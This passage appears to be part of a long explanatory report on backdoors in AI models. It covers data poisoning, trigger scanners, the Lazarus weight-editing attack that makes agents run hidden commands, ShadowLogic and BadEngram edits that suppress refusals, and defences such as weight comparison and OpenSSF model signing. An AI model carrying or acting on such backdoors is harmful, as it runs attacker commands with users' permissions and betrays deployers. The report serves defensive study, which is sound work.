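Her ten examples are not directly comparable to the 250 documents. Paxton-Fear had the finished model and controlled everything it learned in the last stage of training, and no developer filtered her data or trained the model further afterwards. The attacker in the pre-training experiment controls only a few web pages, but if the attack works, the developer distributes the compromised model under its own name. Somebody in Paxton-Fear's position still has to persuade people to download the altered copy, for example through an impostor repository.

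The insecure code is a more realistic harm than gibberish. Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model always writes vulnerable code, a buyer can find the fault by running an ordinary security scanner on a sample of its output. A model that wrote vulnerable code only for one customer would be much harder to catch.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A buyer who has the original weights can compare them with those of a suspicious derived model. If the poison entered during pre-training, the developer's own release contains the backdoor, so there is no clean original to compare against. Standard performance tests are of little use without one. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes models with planted backdoors that scored almost the same as a cleanly fine-tuned control on three common tests. On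 a fourth test, TruthfulQA, their scores differed from the control's by between −7.5 and +10 points, but a buyer without a clean control could not see that difference.

The usual alternative is to look for the trigger. This method began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a limited number of labels. For each label, a scanner searches for a small patch that makes the model assign that label to almost any picture. It can search efficiently by adjusting the patch's pixels in small steps that make the label more likely. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a trigger.

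Text makes the search much harder because words can't be changed in small steps as pixels can, and a trigger of k tokens has about 30,000^k possibilities (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A five-token trigger has about 24 billion trillion. Scanners also have to exclude words that naturally lead to the suspected response, since these cause false alarms.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, at Purdue University and elsewhere, built a scanner called BAIT that searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A backdoored model has learned to produce a fixed sentence in which each word strongly predicts the next. If the scanner supplies an ordinary prompt and the sentence's first token, the model may complete the rest without the trigger. The scanner can try every possible first token, since there are only tens of thousands. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box,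 Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger can't detect poisoning that works without one.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce the data that poisoned it. The Microsoft team gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for how it picks words. Models memorise some of their fine-tuning examples, and the poisoned ones are especially easy to extract. In tests on twelve backdoored copies of a small Microsoft model, the output resembled poisoned examples more often and more closely than it resembled clean ones.

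The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output, places each in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The first is a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. A real trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. A real trigger also makes the model's answers more predictable and sharply different from its answers without the string. The scanner combines these measurements into a score and lists the most suspicious strings.

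A search for a backdoor doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. However, the language-switching and fine-tuned models of Souly and colleagues mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

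*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's February announcement of its scanner, reports tests on clean and backdoored open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It describes the scanner as effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, but no reference copy, further training or prior knowledge of the trigger or the harm. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases in which models wrote varied insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

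Its use against the 250-document attack is also limited because Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples make up a sizeable part of a small dataset. It is not yet known whether a model would also reproduce 250 documents scattered among hundreds of millions in pre-training.

The method also depends on the trigger appearing as a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the extraction idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so this result tests only the scanner's premise. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that respond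 to pieces of text scattered across a conversation or to fine-tuning of the model. A list of recurring strings is unlikely to expose any of these.

A scanner must also be able to clear a clean model, or buyers will learn to ignore it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested another scanner that can work without a reference copy on 22 models, some of which had backdoors from edits to their finished weights. It labelled four of the five backdoored models as "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious". A "backdoored" label was therefore informative, but it cleared none of the models. Tanveer had also used these same models to develop the scanner.

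### BadBone and the limits of a clean scan

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in models that classify images. A company can cheaply adapt such a model to a new task by leaving its weights unchanged and learning a "visual prompt", a border of pixels added to every picture. The backdoor works only when a picture has both a learned border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. To plant it, the attacker repeatedly imitates the company's adaptation and then adjusts the model. On one standard set of pictures, a poisoned model with a border assigned 98.66 per cent of triggered images to the attacker's chosen label. In a test without the border, the white square had no more effect than on a clean model.

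The team tried six published defences on models prepared for that set of pictures. Three look for backdoors, and three try to remove them.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger for each label | Rated all six poisoned models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons and looks for abnormal effects | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | Uses classifiers trained on 400 clean and backdoored models | Caught both models of one design, mostly missed the other four |
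| NAD | Retrains the model on clean images | Left the backdoor largely working |
| CLP | Cuts out suspicious parts of the network | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.5 to 52.1 per cent |
| D-BR | Retrains after separating suspicious examples | Left the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 13.9 per cent |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* and Yang and colleagues both attribute the clean ratings to dormancy. Dormancy can't fully explain the first three rows, because the team ran those detectors on models with the border already in place. Three of the six models also had no single target label, since the attacker wanted only to cause errors, so a search for one suspicious label is poorly suited to them.

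An attacker must supply the model, know roughly what the customer will use it for, and rely on the customer to follow the supplier's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. When the team prepared a model with photographs of faces and then adapted it to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked in 79 per cent of cases, but accuracy on normal pictures was 11.5 per cent, which any customer would notice. With better preparation, the poisoned models were more accurate than clean ones at the customer's task, in one case scoring 91 per cent against 52 per cent, so a customer comparing suppliers might well choose the poisoned model. Help Net Security says researchers have no record of the attack in a deployed system. These results also do not show that the same design would work in a language model.

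### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Better scanners could presumably catch BadBone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether any scanner could catch every backdoor, and prove that under standard assumptions of cryptography none can. They consider a customer who pays an outside contractor to train a classifier. The contractor delivers either an honest model or a backdoored one. The backdoor counts as undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a practical amount of time, the difference

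|Pr[D(honest) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the length of the contractor's secret key. Here D = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. In practice, the customer can do no better than guess.

The first result covers customers who can only send inputs and read answers. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. The contractor adds a signature check to any model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the contractor wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. To find an input that exposes the difference, a customer would have to forge a signature. A customer who can examine the model's internal structure may still notice the added check.

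The second result rules out that last possibility for one kind of model. In random-feature learning, the program first draws a large set of random numbers, which determine what the model measures in each input, and then trains only the final step. The contractor uses the agreed data and training program but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Even a customer who has all the weights and the training data can't distinguish these numbers from honestly drawn ones. The main construction assumes that no practical algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which amounts to finding a hidden wave-like pattern in random-looking points.

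Together, the results rule out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor, though the second result doesn't cover the way developers normally train language models. They don't imply that real backdoors are undetectable, since an attacker may not use such a construction or may use it badly. A customer could also prevent the second attack by controlling the source of random numbers. In both cases the contractor controls part of the training process, unlike someone who only publishes web pages.

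*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose only influence on training is a set of examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not. If a model trained on them recognises new triggers, it has learned the attacker's rule from the examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the backdoor doesn't work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together, while with a cryptographically hard one both stayed at chance.

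The argument doesn't cover attackers who influence training in other ways or write a secret directly into the weights. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko accepts that access to the weights doesn't provide them. Investigators might collect some after an attack, but a buyer deciding whether to install a model normally has none.

### Filtering the data and training further

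Developers can try to remove poisoned documents before training. Those in the 250-document experiment would be fairly easy to find, because their long runs of random tokens look nothing like normal writing. An attacker who wants a model to write insecure code can use fluent text and plausible programs instead. The filters developers use on training data are automatic and built for volume, according to a newsletter summary of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf and colleagues, 2026), so adding text to the web is easy and knowing what a dataset contains is hard. Souly and colleagues also mention a technique that teaches a model to give a particular response to a prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. But they note that the attacker has to act first, and the developer can then use newer methods to inspect both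 the data and the finished model.

Further training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger slowly lost its effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Briefly reports a faster method, in which 50 to 100 examples showing the model how to ignore the trigger made a 250-document backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. It suggests that simple backdoors might not survive the safety training that companies already do, with millions of examples. But a developer can write examples of how to ignore a trigger only after finding it.

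Results for safety training that doesn't target the trigger are mixed. In experiments by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training, and one kind made them harder to detect. The researchers planted these backdoors after pre-training, so the backdoors may have been more durable than ones planted through a few web pages. Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors planted during pre-training to make a model produce gibberish could survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, although with a much larger share of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

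A buyer can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. On a backdoored test model, they scored over 99 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Attackers can prepare for this too, and the LessWrong post describes backdoors trained to keep the model's internal activity on poisoned inputs identical to a clean model's. Buyers can't filter the training data themselves because filtering happens before they get the model, so they have to rely on the developer's records of what went into the data.

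## The Lazarus experiment: hidden behaviour planted by editing finished weights

An attacker who can change a model's finished weights doesn't need to influence its training data. In 2023 the security company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it stated one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and showed that it still did well on standard tests. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method of editing weights so that an AI agent issues a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears in the text it is processing. The Microsoft team credits the central idea to Claude Code, which came up with it in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

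### A few dormant neurons

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron is a small group of weights that makes certain next tokens more likely when some pattern appears in the text so far. Many neurons have almost no effect on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 carefully chosen neurons in the last layer of two models and found that, on average, at most about 2 per cent of the probability shifted between possible next tokens.

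Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons so that each responds to the trigger and forces one token of the command. The team changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, as well as six neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and seven in Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, which is typical for a model of Nemotron's size, seven neurons contain about 84,000 of its 8 billion weights, or one in 95,000. Editing by hand can evidently fit a behaviour into very few weights, whereas training spreads it over many.

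Two press accounts, ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, give a different number, ten neurons. TechRadar's figure may well be correct, because it refers to a separate demonstration and a longer command needs more neurons. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues changed 60 neurons so that a single edit could produce the same command in the formats of several agent programs.

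The attacker has to alter the weights before an organisation deploys the model, but needs no control over the agent program, its instructions or the computer it runs on. The edit takes enough computing power to run the model and make a few hundred small adjustments to the chosen neurons, far less than training requires. A volunteer who uploads a quantized copy has the necessary access, as does an employee who can write to the developer's model storage. The OpenAI agents that collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in July also had this access.

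### How reliably the trigger worked

The researchers tested triggers in the user's request and in text that appears while the agent works, such as a program's output. In most tests, the hidden command only printed a harmless marker phrase.

With a trigger of the second kind, the edited Nemotron model predicted the whole command in 99.7 per cent of test cases. The researchers fitted that edit on 2,405 examples, but 23 were enough to reach 98.8 per cent. Qwen was harder to control, at 83.7 per cent with the full set of examples and 51 per cent with 23. Gemma reached 98.7 per cent or more on the data the researchers used to choose settings. That figure is probably too high, because Qwen reached 98 per cent on the equivalent data but only 83.7 per cent in the final test.

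These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers gave the model the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether it predicted the next one. When they let the edited Nemotron model write freely, it produced the command in about 99 per cent of triggered cases. The paper's summary reports that the command never appeared without the trigger. That is true of the recorded sessions, but in free writing the command appeared in 0.14 per cent of untriggered cases (about three in 2,169) for one of the two triggers.

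The 60-neuron edit was less reliable. It produced a complete, correctly formatted command in 75 per cent of cases for one agent program, 26 per cent for a second, and 40 per cent for a third whose format the researchers had left out of the fitting. In most failures with the second program, the command was right but the punctuation around it was wrong, so an attacker who knew which program the victim used would probably do better.

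### Ordinary tests before and after

Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two edited copies on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. None of the questions contained the trigger.

| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in the request | Edited, trigger in later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
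| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The largest drop is on Terminal-Bench, where each edited copy completed 37 of 88 tasks and the original completed 41. Each model had only one attempt per task, so chance could account for a difference of four. Even a real loss of this size would not look suspicious, because many legitimate adaptations lower a model's score on some test by a few points.

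Help Net Security writes that the edited agent also behaves normally during standard safety evaluations. This is probably true, but this comparison covers only mathematics and command-line work.

### The agent demonstration

TechRadar describes a demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the paper. He edited the Nemotron model and used it as an agent to repair a web server. The model did the job properly for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an external script.

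A command of this kind takes only a handful of tokens, but the script it fetches can be any length. The script runs with the agent's permissions. If the agent can use a command line, reach the internet and read stored passwords, the attacker gets roughly the same access as a remote login would give. An agent without internet access would issue the same command, but the download would fail.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates measure predicted commands rather than complete attacks. They call for tests in which triggered models act freely from start to finish.

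### Comparing a model with its base

Microsoft's main advice to defenders, according to Help Net Security, is to compare every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with its declared base, the model its maker says it came from. Microsoft recommends doing this before deploying a model and again after each update.

1. Obtain the base from its developer, or use a copy saved earlier, but don't accept one from whoever supplied the checkpoint. A signed manifest can confirm that the copy is the developer's.
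2. List the tensors in both files. A tensor is a named block of weights, such as the output weights of all the neurons in one layer. The names and shapes should match, and the supplier should explain any extra or missing tensor.
3. Subtract each tensor of the base from its counterpart in the checkpoint. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, every difference should be zero.
4. If the supplier says it fine-tuned the model, calculate the size of the change for each neuron separately, and compare the largest changes with the typical one.
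5. Ask the supplier about any neuron that stands out. The reviewer can also restore its original weights, which should cost little performance if the neuron was dormant.

The fourth step relies on a difference between honest training and hand editing. Fine-tuning changes weights "broadly and diffusely", in Microsoft's words as ITPro quotes them, while Lazarus changes a few neurons by a large amount. The overall size of a change doesn't reveal this. The usual measure is

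size = √(sum of the squared changes).

Suppose a tensor has 100 neurons with four weights each. A legitimate fine-tune shifts all 400 weights by 0.01, some up and some down. An attacker shifts the four weights of one neuron by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Honest fine-tune | Hidden edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 400 | 4 |
| Change in each | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squared changes | 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
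| Overall size | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Size for the most changed neuron | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Size for a typical neuron | 0.02 | 0 |

A reviewer who looks only at the overall size of the change gets 0.2 in both cases. Checking each neuron separately shows that the fine-tune changed all 100 equally, while the edit changed only one, by a large amount. If the attacker genuinely fine-tunes the other 99 neurons to hide the edit, the overall size rises to 0.28, which would not look odd to a reviewer who doesn't know what size to expect. The edited neuron still stands out because its change is ten times the typical one. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, concentrating a fine-tune's entire overall change in seven neurons would change each by about 41 times as much as the fine-tune changed a typical neuron.

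An ordinary computer can read two 16-gigabyte files and subtract one from the other in minutes, and the reviewer does not need to know the trigger or what the hidden behaviour might be.

The rule about concentrated changes has exceptions in both directions. A developer who adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary legitimately makes large changes to a few rows of one tensor. More seriously, a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, like the ten Paxton-Fear used to plant insecure code, would probably change the weights as widely as any honest fine-tune. A reviewer would see only that the model had changed, as the supplier had said it would. The fourth step therefore tests for edits like Lazarus, not for backdoors in general.

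### How AI agents did as auditors

Zeng and colleagues also asked AI agents to find the edits without the original models for comparison. They used 114 edited checkpoints, made from three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

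| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra was nearly always right when it flagged a model, but it never declared one clean, so it could not help a buyer who wants a sound model approved. Opus declared 143 models clean, but a third of them contained an edit.

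The researchers then built the signs used in such audits into a fixed program. It calculates five statistics from the last layer, such as whether one neuron's weights are unusually large, and combines them into a probability. On checkpoints held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. A false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent is a serious problem for a hub, where almost all uploads are presumably honest. If 10 of 10,000 models contained such an edit, the program would flag about nine of the edited models and about 970 clean ones.

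The paper reports detection and false-alarm rates, although Kevin Kirkwood, security chief of the software company Exabeam, complained to ITPro that Microsoft had recommended AI auditors without giving such rates. He also made a good objection, that catching experimental edits doesn't prove a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The program learned from edits to the same three base models it was later tested on. Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an edit that uses one neuron per token must leave those neurons with weights above a certain size, but the guarantee weakens as the edit spreads over more neurons.

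There are no comparable figures for audits that have access to the original weights. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified weights. Such a comparison works when the edit is the only change, because subtracting one set of weights from the other then exposes every altered weight. Zeng and colleagues did not measure how often an AI agent, or a simple rule, would pick out a Lazarus edit from the changes made by a real fine-tune.

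In one early trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons and recovered the marker phrase without a reference copy. But its instructions happened to name one of those neurons as an example, so the trial provides little evidence about unaided search. In a second session with the same instructions, Claude Opus 5 examined the unedited model and mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

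### Where comparison fails

The comparison needs a reference copy that the attacker could not have changed. If someone downloads both the checkpoint and its base from one hub, an intruder there could make the same edit to both. A developer that suspects one of its own employees needs a saved copy that the employee could not write to.

Conversion causes a different problem, because a quantized copy differs from its base almost everywhere. Rounding a weight of 0.4137 to 0.4 changes it by 0.0137, more than the honest fine-tune did in the example above. An edit of 0.1 would probably still show, but a smaller one could be indistinguishable from the rounding errors. The reviewer can do better by quantizing the base with the same program and settings and checking whether the result matches the copy exactly. This works only if the maker has published those settings. Some methods also adjust the rounding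 using sample text, which the reviewer would need too.

Merging makes an edit even harder to detect. Averaging two models halves the size of an edit present in only one of them and surrounds it with all the ordinary differences between the two. A reviewer with both original models and the merge recipe can repeat the merge and compare the results. If the model is several generations removed from its earliest ancestors, the reviewer has to find the right version of every ancestor, using labels that uploaders wrote themselves. A false label will usually show up as large differences throughout the file, but the reviewer still won't know which model to compare with instead.

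A fault is hardest to detect when it was already in the base model, whether it came from poisoned training data or from an employee who edited the weights just before the developer published them. Comparing weights with the published base then shows no difference. The developer could catch the employee's edit by comparing the release with the last checkpoint saved during training, but outsiders rarely have access to those checkpoints.

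An organisation can still limit the damage when no comparison is possible. Microsoft advises running an agent's commands in an isolated environment, restricting its outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person to approve the riskiest actions. These precautions help against any backdoor that acts through commands, whoever planted it. Microsoft is also working on automatic weight analysis and signatures for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, according to the Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

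### ShadowLogic and the computation graph

Two models with identical weights can still behave differently, because their behaviour also depends on the computation graph, which specifies what calculations to do with the weights and in what order. With a safetensors file, the graph comes from separate program code. Other formats, such as ONNX, which companies use to move models between different software and hardware, store the graph together with the weights.

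In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) planted a backdoor in the graph and left the trained weights unchanged. The three work at HiddenLayer, the company that exposed the fake Privacy Filter. They first calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on 100 harmful requests and on 100 harmless ones, which indicates how its internal state differs when it is about to refuse. They then added operations to the graph that check for a trigger phrase and, if it is present, use this difference to suppress refusals. They disguised the check as ordinary arithmetic.

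Schulz and colleagues tested two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on a standard collection of harmful requests. Both original models refused every request. With the trigger, the altered Phi-3 complied with 62 per cent of them and the altered Llama with 70 per cent. The extra operations added about 5 milliseconds to an answer that took 400, a delay no user would notice. They did not test whether the backdoor survives further fine-tuning, though they cite earlier work on image models in which a similar backdoor survived.

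Subtracting the altered model's trained weights from the original's gives zero everywhere. Checksums that cover only the weights therefore miss the attack, but a hash of the complete ONNX file changes when anybody adds an operation. Schulz and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that traditional checksums are ineffective. The second step of the comparison might also expose the attack, because the added operations need a few constants, which can appear as extra tensors.

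Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, comparing each deployed graph with a stored one, and keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases. Legitimate changes also complicate this, because conversion programs routinely rearrange a graph to make it run faster, so two untampered copies of one model can have different graphs. The copies can even behave differently. Schulz and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 30 per cent of image classifiers and similar models changed in accuracy after a standard ONNX optimisation. A registry would therefore need an entry for each combination of model, conversion program and settings, or a reviewer would have to repeat the conversion from the developer's original files.

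## OpenSSF Model Signing: proving that a file is the one its maker released

To check that a download matches a developer's release, a user needs trustworthy hashes of every file in it. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard for publishing those hashes under a digital signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its signing program in April 2025 and announced the specification in June. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer led the work.

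### From a folder of files to a signature

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that treats a model as a folder and covers everything in it with a single signature.

1. The signing program computes a hash, usually SHA-256, of every file: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and any program code.
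2. It writes each file's path and hash into a manifest with a fixed layout, because the same list written in two ways would have two different hashes.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and any certificate a verifier will need in one small file, which the developer publishes beside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

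Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if files were signed separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old configuration. A single signature over the whole list prevents this. The signature is also kept in its own file, so OMS works with any model format and on any hub that accepts ordinary files.

The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other auxiliary files and succeeds when a developer has signed only the weights. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, developers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as code that anyone may adjust.

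### An example with three files

Suppose a developer signs a three-file model, and an intruder at the hub then alters the weights, deletes the configuration and adds a script. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 5c1e… | 90b7… | Altered |
| tokenizer.json | a834… | a834… | Unchanged |
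| config.json | 2f6d… | none | Removed |
| loader.py | none | e71a… | Added |

Any one of the three changes causes the program to reject the model. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting config.json from a signed copy of an IBM Granite model makes verification fail with the message "Signature mismatch".

An intruder who alters a model's files can't forge the developer's signature, but could list the altered files in a new manifest and sign it with another key. That signature would be valid, and the check rejects it only because the user has to specify whose signature to expect. A user who copies the expected name from the page that offers the model gets no protection, because the maker of an impostor repository can sign the files and name himself there as the signer.

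A signature check can still pass if a hub serves an older release with its original signature, perhaps one with a known fault, or a different model by the same developer under the wrong name. To rule these out, the user also has to know which release to expect. The developer can help by announcing the release's root hash, a single hash computed from the whole manifest, somewhere other than the hub. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), overlooks these substitutions when it claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. A hub could also remove the signature, and a user who accepts unsigned models would not notice.

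CoSAI notes that because the manifest has a separate hash for each file, a user can check just the files they need. This saves time when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. A partial check would miss the added script in the example, so the user must also make sure that nothing loads it.

### Three ways to hold the key

OMS lets developers choose how to prove that a key is theirs. The default is Sigstore, a free public signing service, so they don't have to keep a long-term key. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job identifies itself in a similar way. The signing program creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the developer's e-mail address or to the job. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The program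 then discards the private key so nobody can steal it later. Sigstore records the signature, the certificate and the time of signing in a public transparency log, so a user can confirm years later that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

The log is a tree of hashes. The service hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. Changing any entry would change the top hash. To prove that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one, the service supplies about 30 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The user's program combines them with the entry's own hash to recompute the top hash. Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can also check that the service has only added entries since then.

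Somebody who breaks into a developer's Google account can sign a model in the developer's name, but the signature will appear in the log. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore tells developers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. If nobody watches, the log helps only after an incident. The log also can't ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google said it did when announcing the program in April 2025. A developer could sign two versions and send one to a chosen customer. Both signatures would appear in the log, but somebody would have to notice the extra one and ask about it.

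The second method uses an ordinary certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to an organisation. The organisation usually keeps the matching private key for months or years. A thief who copies that key can sign models until the organisation notices and cancels the certificate. An organisation can also issue a certificate to itself, though Red Hat warns that many companies' security policies discourage this.

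The third method is a key pair with no statement about who owns it, so the user has to get the public key from the developer by a route that an attacker does not control. This can work well inside one company. OMS also supports hardware devices that hold the private key and sign without releasing it.

| Method | What the signer must protect | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | A login account or an automated job | The login provider and Sigstore's certificate service and log |
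| Ordinary certificate | A private key used for months or years | The authority that issued the certificate |
| Bare key pair | A private key with no expiry date | The route by which the public key arrived |

### Hashing hundreds of gigabytes

A program has to read all of a file to hash it, and some models are very large. The copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Nvidia's catalogue takes up 131 gigabytes. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that hashing 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, and that a model approaching a terabyte can take tens of minutes. They add that a company may have to verify dozens of model variants a day.

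The simplest remedy is to hash in parallel. SHA-256 must process its input in order, so a single hash can use only one processor core. The OMS program can divide a large file into pieces, hash several at once and list every piece in the manifest. If one core hashes a gigabyte per second, Llama 3.1 takes a little over two minutes on one core and about eight seconds on sixteen, provided the disk can deliver 16 gigabytes per second. A typical fast drive delivers 7 gigabytes per second, so the job takes at least about 19 seconds however many cores there are.

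Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, move the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. They say this cuts signing from minutes to seconds, with a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That delay implies a rate of more than a terabyte per second, which is about the full speed they give for a GPU's own memory. The rate is possible only for weights already in that memory, since the connection to the rest of the computer is much slower. But the weights have to be copied to the GPU anyway before the model can run, so hashing them on arrival could add very little time.

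Incremental hashing saves work when only part of a model changes. For example, a signer can divide a 100-gigabyte model into 1,024 pieces of about 100 megabytes and arrange their hashes in a tree like the one in Sigstore's log. If one piece then changes, the signer rehashes that piece and recomputes the ten hashes above it, without reading the other 99.9 gigabytes. This helps a developer who adds a small adapter or corrects a configuration file, but is less useful for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model. A user who has just downloaded the model still has to read all of it, because any piece could have been altered.

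CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it, because a check made at download cannot detect later changes to the files on the user's disk. Spoczynski and Melara warn that if the main processor checks the files and then passes them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could still alter the weights in the short gap between the two steps.

### BadEngram

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a signed manifest against a working backdoor. The team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research laboratory, altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026. About 51 billion of its 176 billion weights form a memory table. Short sequences of tokens in the text retrieve stored values from the table, and a much smaller group of weights determines how strongly those values influence the rest of the model.

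The researchers retrained only the small connecting group, which has 32.8 million weights in six tensors, or 0.019 per cent of the model. They made one altered copy for each of two standard collections of harmful requests. With a trigger phrase in the prompt, the copies complied with 47.8 per cent of the requests in one collection and 64 per cent in the other. Without the phrase, the rates were 0.9 per cent and zero. One of the copies answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion.

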